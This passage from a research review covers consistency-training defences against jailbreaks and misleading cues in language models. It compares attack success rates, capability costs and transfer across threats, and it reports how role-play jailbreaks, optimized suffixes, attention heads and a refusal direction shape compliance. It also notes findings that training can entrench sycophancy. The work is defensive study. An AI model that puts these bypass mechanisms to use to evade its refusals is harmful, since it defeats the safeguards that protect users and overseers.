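The reversal may come from the kind of model, since BCT trains the model to reproduce hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens, while ACT's task stays the same size. The location also fits the 138-model study, which found that harmless fine-tuning moves the representations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones at the end of the template. Shah and colleagues found a single direction there that controlled refusal. Adding it to an undefended model's activations made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT-trained model's activations made it comply again.

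### Training on the model's current answers

BCT generates its targets once, before training, and then has the model imitate them. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write its own answer to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores each token of that answer. The penalty for token *y*ₜ is

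$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid p', y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the model begins its answer to a jailbreak with "Sure". It gives that word a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy, shown the plain request, gives it only 0.001. The penalty is log 600, or about 6.4. If the model instead begins a refusal with a word to which it gives a probability of 0.3 and the copy gives 0.9, the penalty is about −1.1, so training makes that opening more likely. Training on the model's current answers corrects the mistakes it actually makes, rather than only showing it text it might not have written.

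The researchers trained on 100 HarmBench requests with jailbroken variants and tested on 100 others. Against fixed jailbreaks, both methods kept the attack success rate at 4.1% or less, compared with 32% to 38% for the untrained models. A harder test used an attacker that had learned from each defended model's responses. The attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts each on each of 83 requests, and an attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked.

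| Model | Untrained | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The paper's main text gives lower BCT figures for the two Qwen models, about 12% and 4%. On-policy training comes out ahead either way.)

The results on capability tests are less favorable than the paper's title suggests. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, MATH-500 has math problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit or a set number of bullet points.

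| Model and training | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
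| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

BCT severely damaged gpt-oss-20b, which afterward scored well below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, so its perfect resistance to attacks means little. On-policy training damaged that model much less but lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 20 points on both science and mathematics.

The IFEval results matter most for jailbreaks that work through formats such as lists. On-policy training to disregard fictional framings lowered the IFEval score by 8 to 16 points in all three models, which means they became worse at following ordinary instructions about how to write an answer. The experiment can't show whether the models had learned to ignore such instructions or had become less capable, but a defense against harmful lists would need to avoid this side effect.

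### From one threat to another

If consistency training taught models to ignore irrelevant text in general, training against one kind of irrelevant text should help against others. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BCT, ACT and two new methods. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activations inside the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how much each token attends to the others.

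The table gives averages over five models, each trained and tested on the same threat. The third column shows what share of a suggested wrong answer's original influence remained on new questions.

| Method | What it matches | Influence left | ClearHarm ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | 100% | 35% |
| BCT | Output tokens | 78% | 36% |
| ACT | Activations between layers | 4% | Unclear |
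| MLPCT | Activations in the MLP blocks | 19% | 37% |
| AttCT | Attention patterns | 2% | 27% |

(The paper lists a ClearHarm figure of 36% for ACT but also states that it didn't evaluate ACT on jailbreaks.)

Three of the methods largely or almost entirely eliminated the influence of suggested answers, but only AttCT reduced jailbreaks on average. With AttCT, the ASR fell by about half in two Gemma models but rose from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training. It is surprising that BCT didn't reduce jailbreaks, since it worked in the other studies. The training may have been too weak, because BCT also did little against suggested answers here.

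Gautam and colleagues then tested models trained on one threat against the others, using Gemma 3 27B. BCT on jailbreaks reduced the influence of suggested answers to 42% of its original level and made the model's replies to repeated rejection sound less distressed. However, the ASR on jailbreaks was 51%, compared with 49% before training. MLPCT on suggested answers removed nearly all of their influence but lowered the jailbreak ASR only to 47%.

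The paper also reports that training against distress raised the jailbreak ASR from 49% to 87%, but its appendix gives 87% as the share of harmful requests that the same model refused, which would be a large improvement. One of these figures must be wrong, so this result can't support the claim that consistency training sometimes makes other threats worse.

A Gemma model trained with BCT to ignore biographical facts about one person learned to ignore such facts about other people too. Before BCT, when given 32 facts about a person, the model took on that person's identity 93% of the time for harmful figures and 97% for harmless ones. After BCT with facts about Hitler, it did not take on the identity of any of the 44 people tested, including Ada Lovelace and Mozart. BCT with facts about Gandhi had the same effect.

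### Attention to the added text

Gautam and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by drawing attention from the request to the added text. They combined up to 198 AdvBench requests per model with four role-play jailbreaks and measured attention in three open models. The jailbreaks did draw attention to the added text, but by the same amount whether the model complied or refused, so attention to the added text did not predict compliance.

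They next sampled 100 answers to a single jailbreak prompt, so whether an answer complied or refused depended only on chance. In two of three models, a linear probe could predict from activations early in the answer whether it would comply or refuse. Since the prompt was identical each time, the probe must have been detecting the effects of the words already written. This fits the evidence that the opening of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses.

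Removing selected attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, nevertheless lowered compliance with jailbreaks and left answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Weakening those heads had little consistent effect. So attention contributes to compliance, but total attention to the added text is too crude a measure of that contribution.

Optimized suffixes may behave differently. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B and attributes the strength of such suffixes to attention. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which concerns readable role-play prompts rather than strings found by a gradient search.

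### Right and wrong hints

A model that ignores all hints will ignore the good ones along with the misleading ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether consistency training teaches a model to tell good hints from misleading ones. They define a cue as text that points to an answer without giving evidence.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate-matching consistency training (RMCT). All four methods used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of them. RMCT samples many answers and rewards the model for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. The researchers recorded their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

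To measure harmful-cue following, they took the questions that a model answered correctly by itself and counted how often a wrong cue changed its answer to the cued one. To measure helpful-cue following, they took the questions that it got wrong and counted how often a correct cue fixed the answer. If *D*<sub>harm</sub> and *D*<sub>help</sub> are the drops in these two rates after training, a selective method should satisfy

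$$D_{\text{harm}} \ge 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{help}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{harm}}.$$

All four methods made the models follow harmful cues (wrong suggestions) less, but they reduced how much the models followed helpful cues even more. On Gemma, the drop for helpful cues was 1.10 to 1.32 times the drop for harmful ones. On Llama, the ratio was 1.24 to 1.36 for three of the methods. It was 3.55 for BCT, because BCT barely reduced how much Llama followed harmful cues.

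The researchers also compared right and wrong cues on the same questions, all of which the model answered wrongly without a cue. Before training, the models followed either kind of cue more than half the time. Training reduced how often they followed each kind by about the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points.

This second test is demanding because a model that can't answer the question itself may be unable to identify the correct cue. The first comparison is fairer, since a sensible model could keep its own answer when confident and accept advice when unsure, but the trained models didn't do that either.

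The loss function helps explain why. In BCT, the target *y* comes from the original model's distribution *p*₀ for the plain question *x*, so it doesn't depend on the cue *c*. For a one-letter answer, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big] = H\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

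The entropy *H* is fixed, and the divergence KL is zero only when the trained model gives the same probabilities with the cue as the original did without it. A model therefore gets the best possible score when no cue affects it. Even when the cue was correct, the BCT target disagreed with it on 144 of 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

### Cues in new places and new forms

In training, the cue always came before the question. On test questions with the cue at the front, every method reduced how often models followed harmful cues by 80% to 100%. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT achieved a reduction of only 14% to 28%. With the cue at the very end of the prompt, their reduction was less than 10%, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more often than before. RMCT's effect on Llama depended much less on the cue's position.

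Gemma trained with RMCT also seemed robust at first, but it had developed a preference for the letter D, which it answered on 54% of plain questions. Such a model ignores most suggestions because it favors D, not because it has learned to disregard them, much as a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

The position effect is a concern for defenses against adversarial suffixes, because these normally come at the end of the prompt. Training BCT with cues at all four positions helped somewhat. BCT then also worked at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it lost half its effect at the front, and it did not become more selective.

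Training also gave the models weak protection against five kinds of cue they had not seen, such as a distracting argument or an earlier answer planted in the conversation. BCT reduced how often Llama followed harmful cues of these kinds by only 0.05 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues then changed BCT's targets to account for whether the cue was right. The first version shifted the model's answers toward the cue, as if it were correct with a given probability. The second used the correct answers to decide which targets to keep or change. With both versions, the model followed helpful cues more than with ordinary BCT, but it also resisted wrong cues less. On Gemma, the ratio of the drop in following helpful cues to the drop in following wrong ones was 1.45 for the first version, 1.06 for the second and 1.26 for ordinary BCT. The goal was at most 0.5.

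A small set of attention heads carries the influence of cues to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had therefore reduced this mechanism's influence without replacing it. Later fine-tuning on harmless instructions made the models follow cues more, but it did the same to the original model, so the researchers couldn't show that consistency training is especially easy to undo.

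### What the studies trained and tested

The studies differ in how new their test prompts really were.

| Study | Added or changed text in training | What was new at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | Suggested answers, or role-play, added text and long lists of requests | Other questions and requests, with a mix of old and new jailbreaks |
| Shah and colleagues | Jailbreak rewrites of harmful requests | Other requests, and rewrites by a trained attacker |
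| Han and colleagues | Role-play and scenario rewrites | Other requests, and rewrites by a trained attacker |
| Gautam and colleagues | One threat at a time, such as suggested answers or jailbreaks | Other threats and other personas |
| Gupta and colleagues | A suggested answer before the question | Five other kinds of cue, new wordings and three new positions |

Irpan and colleagues included adversarial prefixes and suffixes but don't specify whether an optimizer such as GCG produced them, and they report no separate results for them. The other four studies used no optimized suffixes in their jailbreak or cue experiments. None of the five studies tested whether a model still refuses a harmful request when only the answer format changes.

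*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) comes closest to a format test. One of its seven methods has a model answer in its standard format, with written-out reasoning, and as JSON. The method keeps an answer for training only if the standard version agrees with at least one of the others. In models deliberately trained to misbehave, this reduced broad misalignment in about three-quarters of runs but more often increased sycophancy. Developers can therefore train models for consistency across formats, but this method used formats to select answers, not to try to bypass refusals.

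### Following a request for a list and still refusing

A numbered list is irrelevant to whether a model should answer, but relevant to how. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two kinds of consistency that help make this precise. A model is invariant to a change *g* if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output changes in a corresponding way:

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)).$$

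Suppose a transformation *g* adds "as a numbered list" to a request. The model's decision to answer or refuse should be invariant to *g*, meaning it stays the same, but the layout of any answer should be equivariant, meaning it changes with the request, from prose to a list.

Ordinary BCT doesn't separate the two. If a harmless prompt asked for a list of ways to stay motivated, BCT would use the model's prose answer to the plain question as the target, which would teach the model to ignore the request for a list. Training only on harmful pairs avoids that, but the model could then learn to refuse every request for a list, much as R2D2 may have learned to refuse anything with a suffix. The data therefore need both harmful and harmless requests in the same format, as in suffix training. The original model's numbered list can be the target for the harmless request, and its refusal of the plain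 version can be the target for the harmful one.

Correcting the targets didn't make the models in the cue experiments selective, so this might fail too. But there is reason to expect better, because models often don't know which suggestions are correct, whereas refusing only harmful lists just requires them to recognize harmful requests. The 138-model study found that models can still do so after fine-tuning has weakened their refusals. SafeStyle's matched refusals, which kept models safe while they learned a style, also suggest that this kind of selectivity is possible.

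Such training would need the tests that Gupta and colleagues recommend, adapted for formats such as lists. Researchers would check the model's responses to harmless requests for lists as well as harmful ones, put the format instruction in several places in the prompt, and try formats that weren't in the training data.

The source of the targets matters if someone has already fine-tuned the model on lists. Africa and Mani stress that training for consistency can reinforce whatever the model already does, including bad behavior. In their experiments, all seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. A model that has lost its refusals would give a harmful answer to the plain request, and consistency training would then use that answer as the target for the altered prompts. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model refused in plain form. A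 fine-tuning provider could instead generate the refusals with the model from before the customer's training.
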